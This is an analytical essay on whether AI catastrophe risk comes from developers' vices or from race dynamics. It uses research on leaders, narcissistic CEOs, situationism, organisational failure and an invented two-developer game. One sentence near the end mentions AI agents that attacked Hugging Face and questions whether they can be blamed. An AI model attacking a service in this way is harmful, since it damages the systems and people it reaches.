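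To test whether leaders matter, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. Such deaths happen at fairly random times, so if a country's economic growth changes sharply afterwards, the change of leader is a likely reason. They found clear changes in autocracies but not in democracies. Leaders differ in competence and ideas as well as in virtue, so this is not a pure test of character, but it does suggest that individuals matter most when few people can overrule them. That applies to some companies too, such as Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes.

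### Narcissistic chief executives

Vanity is far more common than malevolence, and researchers have tried to measure its effects in business. In *It's all about me* (2007), Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick studied 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. Few chief executives will fill in a personality questionnaire, so the researchers looked for indirect signs of narcissism:

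- how prominently the chief executive's photograph appeared in annual reports
- how prominently the company's press releases featured the chief executive
- how often the chief executive used words such as "I" and "me" in interviews
- how far the chief executive's pay, in cash and in other forms, exceeded that of the second-highest-paid executive

A photograph of the chief executive alone, filling more than half a page, earned the highest score on the first measure. According to the American Management Association's *The Chief Egotistical Officer*, Chatterjee and Hambrick compared the narcissism scores with what each company did in later years. Companies with more narcissistic leaders changed strategy more, made more and larger acquisitions, and had more extreme and more volatile results. On average, they performed no better or worse than the others.

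For a software company, bigger wins may make up for bigger losses. With a technology that could cause a catastrophe, the spread of results matters more than the average, because nobody can make up for the worst result later. Suppose that results follow a bell curve and that a bold leader increases the standard deviation by half without changing the average. The chance of a result at least three of the original standard deviations below average would rise from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 44.

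The study measured commercial boldness, which can be moral. Its narcissism index is also doubtful. In later tests, the index's correlation with a standard narcissism questionnaire was only 0.26 among 601 people playing the part of a chief executive, and 0.15 among 97 real managing directors. Success may raise the score too, since a chief executive has more reason to appear in the annual report after a good year.

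Circumstances seem to affect what narcissistic leaders do. The Strategic Management Society describes newer research in which companies with more narcissistic leaders tended to make more acquisitions when performance was high. Chatterjee and Hambrick later found that highly narcissistic leaders responded less than others to recent performance and more to public praise. The findings are hard to combine, but both suggest that a board can't predict what a leader will do from narcissism alone. If praise matters more to such leaders than results do, admiring coverage of an AI company could encourage its leader to take a risk that the company's test results should have discouraged.

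### The seminarians in a hurry

Some philosophers, known as situationists, doubt that character explains much behaviour. Gilbert Harman argued in 1999 that people habitually credit others' actions to their character when the situation explains them better, and he suggested that character traits as we ordinarily imagine them may not exist. John Doris argued more moderately in *Lack of Character* (2002) that people have "local" traits, such as being honest with friends about money, but that few are honest or brave in every kind of situation. If the situationists are right, a developer who speaks bravely at conferences may not be brave on the day of a launch.

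The best-known experiment they cite is about being in a hurry. In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson reported on 40 students training for religious work at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student had to walk to another building to give a short talk. Half were to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured stranger, and half about jobs for seminary graduates. The researchers told some students they were late, some to go straight over, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

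Some students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan hurried past a man who seemed to need help. Five of the eight students with time to spare offered help, as did ten of the 22 who were just on time, but only one of the ten who were late. Questionnaires about the students' religious motives did not predict who would stop.

These percentages are fragile because the groups were small. In the group with time to spare, each student accounts for more than 12 percentage points. Preparing to speak about the parable may also have made students more likely to stop, since 53 percent of those students did, compared with 29 percent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but a sample of 40 could easily miss a real effect. The questionnaires asked why the students were religious, not how kind they usually were. Hurry also can't explain why some students stopped and others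 didn't when they had the same amount of time.

Darley and Batson suspected that many of the late students felt torn because someone was waiting for them. In a later experiment, Batson and other colleagues found that hurried students were much more likely to stop if they believed their work was not essential to the researcher. Failing to help can therefore come from a sense of duty to somebody else. A developer who skips a safety test to avoid letting down colleagues, patients or investors may feel a similar conflict. But the students had only seconds to decide whether to help a stranger, while AI executives who are still in a hurry have had years of warnings and many chances to ask why.

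Situationists also tend to rely on single acts. The correlation between a personality trait and one action is often only around 0.3, but the psychologists David Funder and Daniel Ozer calculated in 1983 that the effects of situations in several famous experiments, including this one, amounted to correlations of only about 0.4. Traits also predict averages better than single acts. If a trait had a correlation of 0.3 with each of 25 actions, and the actions were otherwise unrelated, its correlation with the person's average would be about 0.84. The choice of a leader could therefore make a large difference over a career. But a leader's character would be a much weaker guide to any single decision, and one decision may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

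In the experimental race for "technological supremacy", a rival's last move predicted a player's unsafe choices, but the player's taste for risk did not. This gives some support to the situationists. Althaus and Baumann note that most psychologists now think behaviour depends on both the person and the situation.

### Who ends up in charge

A race puts pressure on the people in it, and it also affects who enters, who stays and who rises. People who don't much want power or fame are less likely to found a company that aims at superintelligence, and those with serious doubts are more likely to leave. If 200 of a company's 1,000 employees have such doubts and half of them resign, doubters fall from 20 percent of the staff to about 11 percent. Each resignation may be admirable, but together they leave fewer people inside to object.

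Promotion can have the same effect. Suppose 20 percent of qualified candidates for chief executive would take reckless risks. A board that chose at random would pick a reckless one 20 percent of the time. If it interviewed five and always chose the one most willing to push ahead, it would pick a reckless one about 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8^5). Dismissing that person and repeating the process would give the same odds. With three companies, the chance that all had careful leaders would be about 51 percent if the boards chose at random, and less than 4 percent if each chose the candidate most willing to push ahead. Changing how boards choose would therefore reduce the risk much more than removing one bad leader.

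Removing a leader can also be difficult, even for a board with the legal power to do it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

NASA's history suggests that replacing people may change little. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the *Challenger* launch expecting to find that managers had broken rules to keep to the schedule, but she concluded that they had mostly followed them. Seals on the booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights that ended safely, and each safe return made the next piece of damage look more acceptable. In 2003 foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* and fatally damaged its wing. Foam had come loose on earlier flights, and managers had come to accept it. The investigators found the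 same failures of organisation as in the *Challenger* disaster 17 years earlier.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar point about his own industry at the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical. He said that every frontier laboratory, including Anthropic, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing (Olah, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*). He listed the need to make money and stay at the frontier, geopolitical pressure, and "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". He believed that many developers sincerely meant well, but thought these incentives would always influence them. He therefore asked for critics outside the companies, "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

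Olah lists pride and ambition alongside money and geopolitics as forces that act on developers. Ambition can feel that way, but the list blurs a moral difference, because founders can examine their own pride in a way that they can't remove their rivals. As a co-founder of Anthropic, Olah had an interest in presenting the company as unusually honest, though he was asking for scrutiny of it as well as of others.

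### People make the race

The race to build AI results from human decisions, so blaming competition doesn't rule out blaming character. People started each of the companies, invested in them and set their deadlines. Altman proposed OpenAI in 2015 partly so that Google would not build advanced AI first, and the founders of Anthropic chose to add another developer. Legislators decided which rules to pass, and executives can lobby for limits or against them. If greed or vanity drives those decisions, then bad character helps cause the race and also affects how people act within it.

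This reply works better against people with influence over the rules. A junior engineer did not design the race and can do little to change it. Even a chief executive who regrets the race can't end it alone, though the public calls in 2026 for slower development show that one can try. Good motives can also create a race, because someone who enters to keep AI out of careless hands puts pressure on everyone else, just as a greedy competitor would. So we can't conclude that the people who made the race were vicious.

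### Three swaps

One way to test whether a factor causes a disaster is to change only that factor and see whether the disaster still happens. The invented two-developer game allows this because each factor has its own number. In the original version, each developer places no value on its rival's success, both choose to go Fast, and the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent.

| What changes | Chance of catastrophe |
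|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% |
| One developer has much better character | 23% |
| Both developers have much better character | 5% |
| The same people, but no rival | 5% |
| The same people and race, but a harmless technology | 0% |

"Much better character" here means a *v* above about 87, at which a developer would be almost as pleased by its rival's success as by its own. With more ordinary decency, the result would depend on trust. Nobody knows how many people could meet this demanding standard with billions of dollars at stake.

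A selfish developer becomes careful when it has no rival to take the prize. Safe is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90 to it, while Fast is worth only 50. Hubris could still do harm without a rival, as it did in Victor Frankenstein's case. A developer that wrongly thought Fast carried a 6 percent risk would value it at 88, so it would hurry if the delay from taking precautions reduced the value of Safe by more than 2 points.

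The rivalry between the American palaeontologists Edward Drinker Cope and Othniel Charles Marsh is a good historical example of fierce ambition in a harmless field. In the late 19th century they competed to name the most dinosaurs. They bribed people, spied on each other's digs, attacked each other in the newspapers and spent much of their fortunes. In his haste, Cope published a reconstruction of a sea reptile with its head on the end of its tail. Both men were vain and competed fiercely, but the worst results were ruined reputations and mislabelled museum specimens.

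In the game, the risk of catastrophe is 25%. Better people or the absence of a rival would each lower it by 20 percentage points, and a harmless technology would lower it by 25. These reductions add up to 65 points, more than the risk itself, so responsibility can't be divided into separate shares, and the danger comes from the three factors combined. Under these assumptions, "character rather than technology" is a false choice, because there would be no catastrophe if the same vices were combined with a safe technology, or if the same technology were built by patient people under no pressure.

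The swaps give a clear answer only for a particular path to disaster, because different numbers can make one factor dominate. If even a careful winner had a 22 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, perfectly unselfish developers could reduce the risk by only three percentage points, unless they agreed to build nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think present methods are at least that dangerous. At the other extreme, a dictator with a fully obedient AI might cause a catastrophe without any race or misalignment.

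### Cause, blame and remedy

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that when several conditions are all necessary for an event, people usually pick out something abnormal or a deliberate human act as "the" cause. We say a dropped match caused a house fire, and don't mention the oxygen. But if oxygen leaked into a factory process that had to exclude it, we would call the leak the cause. Competition is so normal in business that people can easily overlook it as a cause, as they do the oxygen in a house fire. A reckless executive is more noticeable, which may be part of the reason people find the character explanation appealing.

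Who is to blame is a separate question, because we normally blame people only if they could have known about the danger and had a fair chance to act otherwise. The agents that attacked Hugging Face helped cause the damage, but it is doubtful that anyone can sensibly blame them. A developer under heavy pressure may deserve less blame than one who cut corners out of vanity, even if their systems did the same harm. Pressure is a weaker excuse for people who chose to enter the race, profit from it and have known the risks for years. One person's blame need not reduce another's, so the executive who skipped the tests, the investor who demanded it and the legislator who ignored the warnings could all be fully at fault.

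The easiest thing to change may be neither the cause of a harm nor the person to blame for it. If a driver falls asleep and crosses into oncoming traffic, the driver caused the crash and is probably to blame. But a barrier between the lanes may still be the easiest way to prevent the next crash, because it works however tired the drivers are.

Changing character directly looks difficult, since Althaus and Baumann know of no established treatment for malevolence. They would like tests that candidates for powerful positions could not cheat, but these may be hard to develop. They also suggest screening the people whose feedback shapes an advanced AI system. They point to older protections, such as democracy and the separation of powers, which limit what a bad leader can do even if nobody has recognized the danger. A company could copy these by giving its safety staff a veto, or by requiring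 several people to approve a dangerous training run.

Industry-wide rules can restrain both decent and vicious developers, but people have to write and enforce them, and legislators have ambitions too. By limiting the pace of AI development, they would risk letting a rival country get ahead in order to prevent a disaster that voters might never know they had avoided.
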